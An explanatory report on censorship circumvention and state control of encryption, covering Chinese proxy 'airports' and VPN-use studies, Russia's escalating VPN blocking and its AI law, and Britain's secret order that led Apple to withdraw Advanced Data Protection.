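People in China can get past the firewall cheaply by paying for commercial proxy services, which customers call airports. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (Habib, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 3,431 airports in operation. Between October 2024 and January 2025, the researchers also surveyed 1,667 people who regularly bypass the firewall. Of these, 55 per cent used airports, and those who used nothing else paid a median of $2.80 a month.

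Survey respondents chose circumvention tools for stability more often than for speed or price, which suggests that frequent interruptions bother them more than the subscription price does. The researchers recruited people through online groups devoted to circumvention, so the results describe committed users and cannot show how common circumvention is in China.

An airport, a commercial proxy service, has entry servers inside China and exit servers abroad, reportedly joined by private lines like those that companies lease. The customer connects to a Chinese address, and the traffic avoids the congestion at the firewall. Some of the airports that researchers tested were faster than a direct connection to an unblocked foreign site. Operators advertise access to Netflix and ChatGPT.

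Many of these operators also censor their customers. Of 15 airports that Habib and colleagues tested, 12 blocked websites of Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, and nine blocked overseas news outlets. The operators work illegally from inside China and presumably block these sites to attract less police attention. Their customers can get past the firewall, but many still cannot reach the material that the government most wants to suppress.

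### Why so few people bother

Despite the low price of VPNs, surveys in the 2010s found that only about 3 to 5 per cent of urban residents used one. In her *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017), the political scientist Margaret Roberts attributed this to friction, comparing the firewall to a small tax on information that takes users' time and money. Most people have little reason to get around the firewall when Chinese websites meet their needs. In an interview with Henry Farrell, *China is weaponizing online distraction*, she added that internet users are mostly impatient, so a slight inconvenience can greatly change what they read.

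Her evidence includes surveys of people who knew how to get past the firewall but did not do so. Many said they had no reason to, or that it was too much bother. Very few mentioned fear. People who did use VPNs were younger, richer and better educated than average, and more likely to work for a foreign company. About as many Twitter users posted from mainland China as from Hong Kong, where Twitter was not blocked, although the mainland had around 100 times as many people online.

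Friction also works partly because people do not notice it. In one of Roberts's surveys, only half of urban internet users knew that the firewall existed. Somebody who sees a page fail to load may blame the website or their own computer. People who recognise censorship are often angry about it, and some look for what the government has hidden. A government that publicly announces a ban on a popular service can't rely on people not noticing it.

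### Free access for Beijing students

Low use of VPNs could mean that people find them too troublesome or that they do not want the blocked content. Chen and Yang separated these explanations with an experiment published in the *American Economic Review* in 2019. They recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities in November 2015. Of these, 331 already used a circumvention tool, and the researchers randomly assigned the rest to groups.

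About two-thirds of the assigned students received a free 18-month subscription to one of the best services. It normally cost $25 a month, took less than a minute to set up and then ran automatically. The researchers could see which foreign websites each student visited. They also encouraged some students, chosen at random, to read foreign news.

Among students who received the circumvention tool without encouragement, 55 per cent activated it. The rest had not simply ignored the messages about it, because 86 per cent of students who won a free account with Youku, a Chinese video site, activated that within a week. Of those who activated the tool, 27 per cent made little use of it in the long run, which leaves about 40 per cent of the whole group as active users (0.55 × 0.73).

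These figures roughly show how much of the firewall's effect comes from friction. About 18 per cent of the sample had already got past the firewall. If 40 per cent of the others would use a free and easy tool, friction had been stopping another 33 per cent of the sample. The remaining half made little or no use of the open internet even when somebody else paid and did most of the work. The students were more technically skilled than most Chinese people and came from richer families, so the proportions would differ in the general population.

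Fear does not seem to explain why half the students did not use the service. The researchers told students that it logged their browsing, yet 77 per cent of the men and 62 per cent of the women who used it visited a pornographic site at least once.

Among active users of the tool who were not encouraged to visit foreign news sites, fewer than 5 per cent did so regularly. But this group spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, including 17.5 minutes on Google's services. They were much more interested in useful and entertaining sites than in the political material that the firewall is mainly meant to block. A chatbot that helps with coursework is more like Google than like a foreign newspaper, so demand for a banned chatbot would probably be stronger than demand for blocked news was.

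The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, the researchers sent newsletters describing foreign news sites, and the students' reading hardly changed. They then ran four quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Students with the tool began spending 5.6 minutes a week on the site. They kept reading after the payments stopped, and read more in weeks when it carried stories missing from the Chinese press.

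At the end of the 18 months, about 23 per cent of the encouraged students who had received the tool paid a discounted $4.50 a month to keep it. Many had not known how much they would value foreign news until they tried it. Control by friction is weak in this respect because it depends on people never getting into the habit of reading such news.

Information also spread only slowly to other students. If one student followed foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. Chen and Yang put this rate into a simple model of the student population. It predicted that free access alone would leave most students uninformed, but free access with encouragement would eventually inform nearly everyone.

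### The Instagram block of 2014

China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, three days after sit-in protests began in Hong Kong. Millions of people on the mainland used the photo-sharing service every day, mostly for nonpolitical reasons. Roberts and her colleague William Hobbs used the block to study what happens when a government suddenly takes away something people already have.

Hobbs and Roberts collected 419,279 Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China. Their sample averaged 6,368 different users a day before the block and 3,376 afterwards. The block therefore cut the number of active users by 47 per cent, and the other 53 per cent must have found a way round it. The researchers estimated that 8 to 16 million people got past the firewall to stay on Instagram. The estimate is rough, because few users tag their location and those who do may be keener than the rest.

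Many of these people had not used a VPN before. The VPN Express app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. New Twitter accounts in the mainland sample rose by more than 600 per cent on the day of the block, but there was no similar rise in Hong Kong, which makes the protests an unlikely cause. The new users mostly followed entertainers and athletes, but within a day or so they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users did.

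Views of Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the firewall blocked also rose by about 160,000 from the previous week. Some of the pages that gained the most views were about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 and China's past leaders. Once people had a VPN for Instagram, they could use it to reach everything else the firewall blocked. The Instagram block reduced the number of people on Instagram, but it also led to many more people being able to read what the government had censored for years.

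VPN companies reported more disruption from November 2014, and by January 2015 China had apparently upgraded its firewall. Hobbs and Roberts could not establish that the Instagram block caused this, but it would have been a natural response.

The Instagram block met such resistance because it was sudden and China had no close substitute. By contrast, the government slowed Google's services for several years before blocking them completely in 2014, which gave users time to move to the Chinese search engine Baidu. A ban on all chatbots would leave users with no such replacement.

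Demand can also rise for reasons censors do not control. Roberts cites a survey in which many more people used VPNs in the days after the 2015 Tianjin warehouse explosions. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found a similar increase during the pandemic. People tolerate more inconvenience when they urgently need information, so friction is least reliable in a crisis.

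The filtering also hinders people the government has no wish to hinder. In a 2016 survey that Roberts cites, 71 per cent of American companies in China said that blocked websites hurt their business. Chinese scientists have complained that the firewall slows their research.

### Penalties for sellers and users

China has punished VPN sellers much more severely than their customers. In December 2017 a court in Guangxi sentenced Wu Xiangyang, who had sold VPN access without a licence for several years, to five and a half years in prison and a fine of 500,000 yuan. Operators of "airports" (paid proxy services) try to hide what they sell, and Habib and colleagues found one payment page that claimed to belong to a liquor and tobacco shop. The authorities often take airports down, but the software for starting one is freely available and new operators replace those who are caught.

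Ordinary users have faced a small chance of a modest penalty. According to Chen and Yang, no Chinese law explicitly regulated VPN use when their experiment began. Police have relied on a 1996 regulation that requires international connections to go through state-approved channels and allows fines of up to 15,000 yuan (about $2,100). A man in Guangdong was fined 1,000 yuan in 2018. Known exceptions include a programmer in Hebei who worked for a foreign company through a VPN. Police confiscated more than a million yuan of his earnings, in a case that became public in 2023.

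In 2026 many institutions began putting more pressure on VPN users. China Digital Times' *【立此存照】“使用即违法* (2026), a timeline from a site that archives censored Chinese material, records measures by universities, hospitals and government offices since September. These institutions warned people that using a VPN is illegal, encouraged them to report others and bought equipment to link VPN traffic to named users.

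IANS's *Internet censorship deepens in China as universities tighten surveillance of students* (2026) relays a report by the Myanmar outlet Mizzima News that universities in several provinces made students attend security meetings and sign pledges before a Communist Party leadership meeting in October. The universities also warned students of academic penalties, and some students faced threats to their scholarships.

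A university can catch students who bypass the filter more easily than the police can, because it runs the network and knows who is logged in. Suppose, using invented figures, that a student has a 2 per cent chance each year of being caught and losing a 10,000-yuan scholarship. The expected penalty is 200 yuan a year, almost as much as a year's subscription to an "airport" (a commercial proxy service) at the median price. A fine of 1,000 yuan would need a 20 per cent chance of detection each year to match that.

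China Digital Times' *【CDT周报】第292期* (2026), a weekly digest from November, examined tender documents for the new equipment. Buyers wanted systems that could identify users by real name, profile them, see through encryption and preserve evidence for disciplinary action. The site's editors concluded that the authorities were gradually shifting from blocking connections to catching the people who make them.

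Tender documents list what a buyer hopes to get, and encryption may defeat some of these systems. The systems would still be useful to a university that only needs to know whether a student connected to a VPN, since it can punish the connection without reading the traffic. A student can avoid the campus equipment by using a mobile connection, which leaves the university dependent on informers or help from the telephone company.

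## Russia's restrictions on VPNs, 2017–2026

Russia began filtering the internet much later than China. Telegram, YouTube and Instagram each gained tens of millions of Russian users before the government restricted them, and many of those users turned to VPNs to keep their access. The authorities have been trying to stop VPN use since 2017. VPNs have become less reliable as a result, but more Russians use them than before.

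### The 2017 law and the Telegram block

A law in force since 1 November 2017 left VPNs legal but required VPN companies to stop Russian users from reaching any site on the government's blocklist (Meduza, 2026). If a company refused, the internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, could order network operators to block its service. The law exempted government bodies and businesses that needed unrestricted access for technical reasons.

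In March 2019 Roskomnadzor, Russia's communications regulator, ordered ten VPN services to block the sites banned in Russia. Only Kaspersky, a Moscow company, complied. The foreign services had few staff or assets in Russia to protect, and by complying they would have lost the customers who used a VPN to reach blocked sites.

Roskomnadzor began trying to block Telegram in April 2018, after the messaging service refused to give the FSB, Russia's security service, the keys to users' messages. Telegram moved to addresses rented from Amazon and Google, and its app picked up each new address automatically. Roskomnadzor then blocked whole ranges of addresses, more than 15 million within days. Shops and games that rented from the same companies stopped working, while most Telegram users stayed connected. Roskomnadzor lifted the ban in June 2020.

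### Filtering equipment in every network

By then the government had brought blocking under central control. Roskomnadzor had previously sent network operators a blocklist and left the blocking to them. A "sovereign internet" law that took effect on 1 November 2019 required every operator to install TSPU (a Russian abbreviation for "technical means of countering threats"), machines that inspect traffic as it passes. Roskomnadzor controls them from a central office, so it can now change the rules itself, apply them only in some regions, or slow a service down without cutting it off.

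The equipment's early rules could be crude. When Roskomnadzor slowed Twitter in March 2021, the equipment targeted any site name containing "t.co", Twitter's short address, so it also slowed microsoft.com and reddit.com.

According to Meduza, the government has budgeted about 60 billion rubles to filter traffic over three years, more than ever before. That is about 20 billion a year, or 137 rubles per resident. This does not include what businesses lose when the filters disrupt their connections.

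### How filters recognise a VPN and how services hide it

According to *VPN ещё работает?* (Antipov, 2026), TSPU can examine an encrypted connection's server address, the site's name if encryption does not hide it, and features of the protocol (the rules two devices use to exchange data).

WireGuard, a popular VPN protocol, is easy to recognise by the two messages that set up its encryption keys at the start of a connection. The user's device sends exactly 148 bytes, starting with the byte values 1, 0, 0, 0, and the server replies with exactly 92 bytes, starting with 2, 0, 0, 0. A filter can use this exchange to identify WireGuard with near certainty, without decrypting anything.

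Some developers remove the pattern. AmneziaWG, a modified version of WireGuard, sends packets of random data before the opening messages, changes the length of those messages and replaces their fixed first bytes. But traffic without any pattern is unusual, and China's firewall used this to detect fully encrypted proxies in 2021.

Other tools imitate ordinary web traffic. One called Reality makes the user's opening message look like a request for a well-known permitted website. The message contains a hidden mark that identifies the sender as a customer. If the mark is missing, the VPN server passes the connection on to the real website, so a censor who connects to test the server receives the genuine page.

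A filter can look for flaws in the imitation. The message may name a famous company's site while the address belongs to a cheap rented server, or the user may stay connected all day, which few people do with one website. A filter can also restrict all traffic from foreign data centres. Antipov reports that from 9 June 2025, Russian users' downloads through Cloudflare, an American company that delivers and protects many of the world's websites, stopped after the first 16 kilobytes. Web pages are often more than 100 times that size, so sites behind Cloudflare became unusable. The company attributed the fault to Russian operators' networks and could not fix it. Such a limit would also stop a disguised VPN at the same addresses.

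A draft of Russia's national AI plan proposed using AI to recognise VPNs and raising the effectiveness of blocking to 95 per cent. In October 2026 the digital ministry said that the current draft had no such target. But Amir (2026) points out in *Russia drafted plans for AI that could block 95% of VPNs* that the machine-learning filter has separate funding.

Even with a 95 per cent success rate, the filter's effect on users would depend on how its misses were distributed. If it had an independent 5 per cent chance of missing each server, a VPN service with 50 servers would have a 92 per cent chance of keeping at least one reachable (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). But a filter that learned to recognise the service's protocol could block all 50 at once.

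### Why companies lose their connections

The traffic pattern of a WireGuard connection does not show whether it leads to a company's accounting system or to YouTube. The legal exemption depends on who uses the VPN and why, so Roskomnadzor needs a list of exempt companies' addresses. A company loses its connection if it is missing from the list or changes its address without an update. The government now plans to put corporate networks under strict FSB oversight, according to Meduza.

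Antipov also summarises a forecast by Insikt Group, the research division of the American security company Recorded Future. Its analysts expect more failures of business applications and cloud systems, which could affect foreign companies through their Russian contractors. They think the Russian internet is unlikely to be completely isolated in the near future, partly because Russia depends on foreign platforms. Russian government departments still use Telegram for official announcements.

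The authorities also use an even blunter tool, the whitelist, which lets mobile users reach only services approved in advance. UNITED24 Media, an outlet linked to the Ukrainian state, cites monitoring projects that counted regular mobile internet shutdowns in 62 regions and whitelists in 72. A whitelist stops almost any VPN whose servers are abroad, but it also blocks every harmless service that hasn't been approved. Even an approved shop can fail if its login or payment server is not on the list.

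### Pressure on app stores, advertisers and users

Roskomnadzor also put pressure on the companies that distribute VPNs. In July 2024 Apple removed 25 VPN apps from its Russian store at the regulator's request. Russians still downloaded VPN apps from Google's store 9.2 million times in March 2026, 14 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the newspaper Kommersant cited by Meduza (2026). UNITED24 Media reports that the government also stopped mobile operators from letting customers add money to an Apple account through their phone bill, which made it harder to pay for a VPN.

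Russia began restricting information about VPNs in 2018, when Roskomnadzor forbade network operators to use the page that customers see in place of a blocked site to explain how to get around the block. From March 2024, it could also block websites that promoted ways to get around blocks. Another law, in force from September 2025, introduced fines for advertising VPNs, with a maximum of 500,000 rubles for companies.

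Users face much less legal risk. The interior ministry said in April 2026 that using a VPN does not in itself break Russian law. A person who deliberately searches for material they know to be extremist, with or without a VPN, can be fined 3,000 to 5,000 rubles. Insikt Group's analysts expect the authorities to keep enforcing the restrictions through the owners of online platforms and consider direct punishment of VPN users less likely.

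The Moscow Times (2026) reported in April that Russian websites had started to turn away visitors who used VPNs. According to CEPA, an American policy institute, the government required major sites, mainly banks and marketplaces, to watch for VPN use. People now have to switch off their VPN to open a banking app, order a delivery or use the state services portal, then switch it on again for Telegram. This inconveniences them several times a day, and the police don't have to identify anyone. But Meduza reports that experts told Kommersant people are using these platforms less rather than giving up their VPNs.

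### The hosting ban and the proposed data cap

In spring 2026 the digital ministry asked mobile operators to charge customers extra if they used more than 15 GB of foreign data a month. Meduza's *Russia still hasn’t found an effective way to curb VPNs* gives the planned price as 150 rubles for each additional gigabyte. The measure was aimed at VPNs. Most VPN servers are abroad, so even a visit to a Russian website usually counts as foreign traffic when made through a VPN.

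Under a planned charge on foreign data, someone who used 48 GB in a month would have paid 4,950 rubles, almost the maximum fine for seeking out extremist material. The state could have collected the money without proving an offence or knowing which sites the customer had visited. But the government postponed the charge (Сергеева, 2026, *Минцифры вновь обсуждает введение лимита на зарубежный интернет-трафик*).

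VPN companies could have avoided the charge by renting servers in Russia as entry points, as "airports" do in China. But a law published in June 2026 forbids Russian hosting companies to serve VPN companies. The government also plans a register of violators, who would be unable to sign a hosting contract in Russia for a year.

The proposal returned in a broader form in October 2026. *Forbes* reported that the ministry was considering a cap on foreign data, measured by TSPU equipment, that would apparently cover home connections too. The ministry replied that it was too early to say which measures would reach the final bill. It is not publicly known how large the allowance would be, or whether users who exceeded it would pay more, get slower speeds or lose their connection.

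Experts quoted in Коммерсантъ's *Forbes* (2026) doubted that equipment could reliably separate foreign from Russian traffic in real time. Equipment could look up IP addresses, since Russian networks must report theirs to Roskomnadzor, but a Russian page may load its fonts or videos from abroad, and data between two Russian computers sometimes travels through another country. People who had never used a VPN could therefore use up their allowance of foreign traffic on Russian websites.

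A data cap would also do little to stop people using chatbots, because text uses very little data compared with video. Even at a generous one megabyte for each question and answer, 15 GB would cover 500 of these a day for a month. A user could watch Russian video with the VPN off and turn it on only for the chatbot.

### How many Russians use a VPN

Nobody knows exactly how many people in Russia use VPNs. Download counts are higher than the number of users because many people install several VPNs as backups. Alexei Kozlyuk of the VPN Guild, an industry association, told The Moscow Times (2026) that Roskomnadzor, the regulator, has no figure either. He said that if it could see every VPN connection, it could block them.

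Surveys give a better idea of VPN use, although they ask different questions. Russian Field and ExtremeScan, two independent research groups, have each repeated their own surveys. MAR Consult, a commercial research company, sent its findings to the technology site CNews, which published them in *MAR Consult* (2026). The Institute of Social Marketing asked only whether people had ever used a VPN. The independent project ZaTelecom estimates the number of VPN users from internet searches.

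| Who produced the figure | Date | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian Field | August 2024 to April 2026 | 34%, rising to 40% | Respondents who said they used VPNs |
| ExtremeScan | September 2025 to March 2026 | 27%, rising to 36% | VPN users among internet users |
| Institute of Social Marketing | 2025 | 46% | Respondents who had ever used one |
| ZaTelecom | April 2026 | Up to 66 million people, over 45% of the population | An estimate from search volumes |
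| MAR Consult | June 2026 | 52% | Regular users (27%) and occasional users (25%) |

The repeated surveys are the best evidence that VPN use has grown. Russian Field interviewed 1,600 people by telephone in April 2026, which gives a sampling error of about 2.4 percentage points either way. The six-point rise it found is therefore unlikely to be due to chance if its earlier sample was of similar size. The other figures cannot be combined into a trend, because the difference between 40 and 52 per cent may come entirely from who was asked and how. Some people may also hide their VPN use from telephone interviewers.

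In March 2025 the Levada Center, Russia's best-known independent pollster, found that 84 per cent of older respondents did not use services that give unrestricted internet access, and neither did 78 per cent of those who watched television news several times a day. Among the president's supporters, 65 per cent did not use them, which leaves up to 35 per cent who did. Evidently, many people who get round the government's blocks support the president.

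### Having a VPN and reaching a blocked service

A VPN may fail when its user needs it. In the MAR Consult survey, 30 per cent said that new restrictions had made VPNs much harder to use. Another 21 per cent had run into difficulties but found ways round them, 21 per cent reported slight inconvenience and 16 per cent had noticed no effect. The most common complaint was unstable service and dropped connections, reported by 38 per cent. A third had needed to find and install a new VPN.

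The questions suggest that these percentages refer to the 52 per cent of respondents who used a VPN. If so, only 37 per cent of VPN users had little or no trouble, which is about 19 per cent of all respondents (0.52 × 0.37). Including users who had found ways round their difficulties raises the share to 30 per cent of all respondents.

Ten VPN services told *Verstka*, a Russian news outlet, that blocking had tightened in the week after the September 2026 parliamentary elections. One had replaced eight servers in five days, and two said that Roskomnadzor had blocked the addresses of all their servers. Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026) relays these reports, which are anonymous and hard to check. Kozlyuk said that some other services had noticed no extra pressure, and he saw the blocking as part of a campaign that had been growing since early August.

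The second attempt to block Telegram shows that use can fall without many people leaving. Roskomnadzor began restricting it in August 2025. In the first ten days of April 2026, only 5 per cent of attempts to reach it without a VPN succeeded, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute. The blocking was far more effective than in 2018. Yet Telegram had over 94 million Russian users in the first quarter of 2026, only about 1.5 per cent fewer than in the previous quarter. In a Levada survey in late March, 49 per cent of respondents said they read Telegram channels at least once a week, according to Meduza's *49% of Russians still read Telegram channels despite blocking, Levada poll finds* (2026).

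These people may have been using Telegram less. The head of the telecommunications company Rostelecom said Telegram traffic on one mobile network, T2, had fallen to a tenth of its former level. That figure overstates the decline, because an operator can't recognise Telegram traffic sent through a VPN.

Few Russians had moved to Max, the messaging app the government promotes as a replacement. More than 107 million users had registered, but OSW found that they limited their use of it because of its surveillance features. Three foreign messengers, BiP, KakaoTalk and WeChat, gained a combined 1.2 million or so users in March, far fewer than Telegram's 94 million.

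Observers disagree about how well the state's restrictions are working. In OSW's *Wielki rosyjski firewall* (2025), Domańska and Chawryło describe the state's efforts as increasingly effective and see regular mobile shutdowns as a turning point. In *Kremlin Struggles to Solve a VPN Problem of Its Own Making* (2026), Kolomychenko thinks the state may lose to the many Russians who have learned to evade its scattershot enforcement. The Telegram figures support Kolomychenko's view that many Russians evade the restrictions, but the complaints about reliability suggest that evasion is getting harder. Shutdowns can stop evasion more completely, but they cause disruption that the government has not yet been willing to impose everywhere all the time.

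### The plan to restrict foreign AI services

In March 2026 the digital ministry proposed rules for foreign AI services with more than 500,000 daily users in Russia. According to CoinGeek, citing the state news agency RIA, the services would have had to store users' information in Russia for three years, and from 2027 the government could have banned or restricted those that refused. The proposal covered services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which send users' questions to companies abroad. A lawyer quoted in the report thought Russians could still run Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek in a closed environment inside the country.

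In June, the government dropped the idea of banning foreign AI, according to Известия's *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей* (2026), which was based on the final version of the bill. Under the bill, organisations in sensitive sectors that already use foreign AI may keep it until 2032 if all the data stays in Russia. Other businesses can choose their own technology. The cabinet can still restrict particular uses to Russian models (Интерфакс, 2026).

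President Putin signed the law in July. It took effect on 1 September 2026, except for some provisions that take effect on 1 March 2027. Гончарук (2026) explains in *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* that the law creates two categories of Russian model. A "sovereign" model may contain only Russian components, while a "national" one may include open components from abroad. A Russian company can therefore build a national model on foreign open weights. After the signing, the State Duma, parliament's lower house, said the law does not ban foreign platforms (Москва 24, 2026).

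Even so, Russians lost access to one of those platforms, Claude, because of a decision by its American provider, Anthropic. The company had never officially offered Claude in Russia, but people reached it with VPNs, foreign telephone numbers and middlemen who paid for their subscriptions. In October 2026 Ivan Kopylov of MWS AI, a Russian AI company, said that American providers did not always enforce their bans carefully (Верпета, 2026, *В MWS AI допустили полную блокировку россиян в ChatGPT и Claude*). In mid-November Anthropic extended its ban to employees of companies registered in Russia, even when they are abroad.

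Kopylov estimated that the change affected up to 90 per cent of Russian Claude users. CNews' *До 90% аккаунтов из России потеряли доступ к ИИ Claude* (2026) reports that all these accounts lost access, but Хартия'97's *Почти 90% россиян остались без искусственного интеллекта* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked only some accounts and subjected others to checks. Fewer than 5 per cent of the users who sent in identity documents passed.

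MWS AI based its estimate on industry contacts, social media posts and a survey of paying subscribers, so the true share could be much lower. The company also sells AI to Russian businesses and benefits if they think American services are unreliable. But the effect could be large, because a VPN cannot give a user a foreign passport or a different employer. CNews reports that interest in Chinese models has grown since the change, and that more than half of companies plan to use open models more by spring 2027.

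## Britain's orders to Apple over encrypted backups

In January 2025, the British government ordered Apple to keep a way into its customers' encrypted backups. Apple responded by removing its strongest backup encryption from the British market, and had not brought it back by late November 2026. Most of the VPN companies that Russia ordered to block websites in 2019 could ignore the order because they had few staff or assets in Russia, but Apple has shops, offices and millions of customers in Britain.

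### Who holds the keys

With end-to-end encryption, only the intended devices have the key, so the company that carries or stores the data cannot read it or give the police a readable copy.

Apple's customers use its online storage service, iCloud, to keep photos, files and backup copies of their phones. Apple encrypts all of this, but by default it holds the keys to much of it and can unlock that data when the police bring a warrant. Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an optional setting introduced in 2022, leaves most of those keys only on the customer's devices. Customers who turn it on must set up a recovery contact or recovery key, because Apple cannot restore their data if they lose access.

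In its statement to British customers, Apple listed ten categories of data that only ADP protects with end-to-end encryption, including backups, photos, notes and stored files. Another 15 categories, such as saved passwords and health records, have it by default, as do iMessage and FaceTime. Backups matter most to the police because they can contain messages. MacRumors' *Apple's Data Encryption Changes in the UK Explained* (2025) notes that iCloud backups include Messages. Apple cannot read an iMessage on its way to the recipient, but without ADP it may be able to unlock a copy in the sender's or recipient's backup.

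### A secret order

The government used the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, which lets the Home Secretary, Britain's interior minister, give a telecommunications company a technical capability notice. The notice requires the company to maintain the ability to carry out surveillance warrants. The minister must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance, must approve it. Even with a notice in place, the authorities need a warrant to read a customer's data.

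A notice can oblige a company to remove "electronic protection" that the company, or someone acting for it, has applied. This wording does not cover encryption that customers apply themselves. If someone encrypts a file with GnuPG, a free encryption program, before uploading it to iCloud, Apple did not apply that encryption and has no key to hand over.

Before giving a notice, the minister must consult the company and consider the likely benefits, the cost, the technical feasibility and the number of users. The company must then obey, and if it refuses, the government can ask a court for an injunction. The Act also lets the government serve notices on companies abroad, although it can enforce only some of those in court. A company with property in Britain has more reason to worry, since a court could fine it heavily for defying an injunction.

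The company and its employees may not reveal that a notice exists without the minister's permission. The government's policy was to neither confirm nor deny that one existed. In February 2026 the information regulator, the ICO, decided in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office could give that answer to a freedom of information request.

This secrecy suited an order for a telephone company to prepare for wiretaps, which customers would never notice, but not an order that changed a setting on millions of phones. From 21 February 2025, British customers who tried to turn on ADP saw a message that Apple could no longer offer it in the United Kingdom.

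### The worldwide order and the British one

The *Washington Post* had revealed the order two weeks earlier. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, court papers indicate that the order covered Apple's customers worldwide and required the company to remove encryption where this was "reasonably practicable". Turning off ADP in Britain could not satisfy such an order, because customers elsewhere still had the feature.

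The order's reach drew objections from the American government. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025) recounts that Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote to two members of Congress that forced access to Americans' data would be "a clear and egregious violation" of their privacy. President Trump compared the order to something "that you hear about with China". Martin (2026) points out in *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* that an agreement between the two countries also bars each from intentionally targeting the other's citizens when it requests data.

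In August 2025 the US government announced that Britain had withdrawn its demand, but Apple did not restore Advanced Data Protection. On 1 October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued another notice, this time for British users only. Privacy International complains in *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* that nobody outside the case knows whether "British users" means citizens, residents or anyone in the country. The EFF (2025), an American digital rights group, said the narrower scope did not make the order any better.

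Apple had meanwhile taken the government to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted the first hearing kept off the public list. The judges said this would be "a truly extraordinary step", and in April 2025 they made the existence of the case public. The tribunal dismissed Apple's claim that October because circumstances had changed. Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer quoted by Computer Weekly, suggested that Apple may have expected to lose a challenge to an order limited to Britain.

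Apple filed a new challenge to the British government's demand for encrypted iCloud data on 13 July 2026, according to 杨, in *苹果再度起诉英国政府，反对获取用户iCloud加密数据*. On 19 November the tribunal ruled that the government could no longer refuse to confirm that the notice existed. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, reports that the judges found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised newspaper briefings about an order the government would not officially discuss.

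The notice's contents remain secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. It expects to hear the case in the first half of 2027. One of Apple's five arguments is that the Act does not let ministers regulate the level of security a company offers its customers. If the tribunal agrees, the government may need a new law to keep features like ADP out of Britain. A notice lapses after two years unless the government renews it or adds to it, so one given shortly before the October 2025 report would lapse in the autumn of 2027.

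### What the government obtained

Martin (2026) concludes in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing ADP. This is plausible for the British-only notice. A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its existing ability to help the police. Apple holds the keys to the backups of British customers who never turned on ADP, so it can answer warrants for those backups without building anything new.

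Apple cannot switch ADP off for people in Britain who had already turned it on, because it does not have their keys. It said in February 2025 that they would get a period of time to disable it themselves if they wanted to keep using iCloud. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, found that there was still no deadline 21 months later. The government had stopped new customers from getting ADP, but existing users still had it.

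Apple had three realistic choices. It could build a way into ADP, which would have broken its promise to customers in every country and encouraged other governments to ask for the same access. It could leave the British market and lose the revenue. Or it could withdraw one optional feature and keep selling phones there. The last was by far the least damaging, and Apple had said before the dispute that it would rather withdraw services from Britain than weaken their security. OpenAI had likewise withdrawn ChatGPT from Italy temporarily in 2023 after the country's regulator objected to it.

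Apple's withdrawal of the feature was a compromise for the British government, which wanted access to backups, particularly while its order covered the whole world. Withdrawal would fully satisfy a government that wanted a ban. A company that would fight for years against redesigning its product might therefore quickly obey an order to stop supplying it in one country.

British customers can still get end-to-end encryption for their backups. They can save an encrypted backup of their phone to their own computer, encrypt files before uploading them or use another storage service. Office Watch, a website for users of Microsoft software, suggests opening a second Apple account registered in another country, but warns that switching between two accounts is a nuisance. A VPN alone would probably not help, because the feature depends on where the account is registered rather than where the customer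 appears to be. The methods that work all take more trouble than changing one setting, so many people who would have used ADP will probably go without end-to-end encryption.

### Do offenders change their tools?

The government argues that it needs access because terrorists, child abusers and organised criminals use the same services as everyone else. Two senior technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew the authorities had access. On this view, most offenders, like most customers, keep their phone's default settings even when safer ones exist.

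The officials were drawing on experience, and the government has published no figures on how many suspects used ADP or what they did after Apple withdrew it. The best public support for their view comes from reports of child sexual abuse material. In 2023 technology companies sent about 36 million such reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse, and more than 30 million came from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta had openly scanned its services for these images for years, yet people kept sharing them there. The figures count reports rather than offenders, and one widely shared image can produce thousands of reports, but they still show that many people commit serious offences on services where the company can see them.

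Security researchers reply that the most dangerous offenders will move to other tools and leave everyone else with weaker protection. EncroChat, a network of modified phones, is good evidence that such offenders will move. It had around 10,000 users in Britain, many of them in organised crime, who paid about £1,500 for six months to avoid ordinary phones, even though free encryption programs were available. But the specialist tool did not keep them safe, because French police broke into the network in 2020 and shared its messages with other forces.

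This kind of hacking is also the main alternative to ordering companies to provide access. The GCHQ officials disliked it as a general solution because it gives governments a reason to keep software flaws secret when they should be telling manufacturers to fix them.

The researchers also argue that building any access is dangerous. In Greece in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders took over the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's telephone exchanges and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had entered telephone companies' networks and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. These cases are strong evidence against adding a new way into ADP, but weaker evidence about what happened in Britain, where Apple built no new access and left customers with the protection it gives by default everywhere. Those customers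 face more risk than they would with ADP, since an intruder or dishonest employee who obtained Apple's keys could read their backups. Apple cited the rise in data breaches but did not name a theft that ADP would have prevented.

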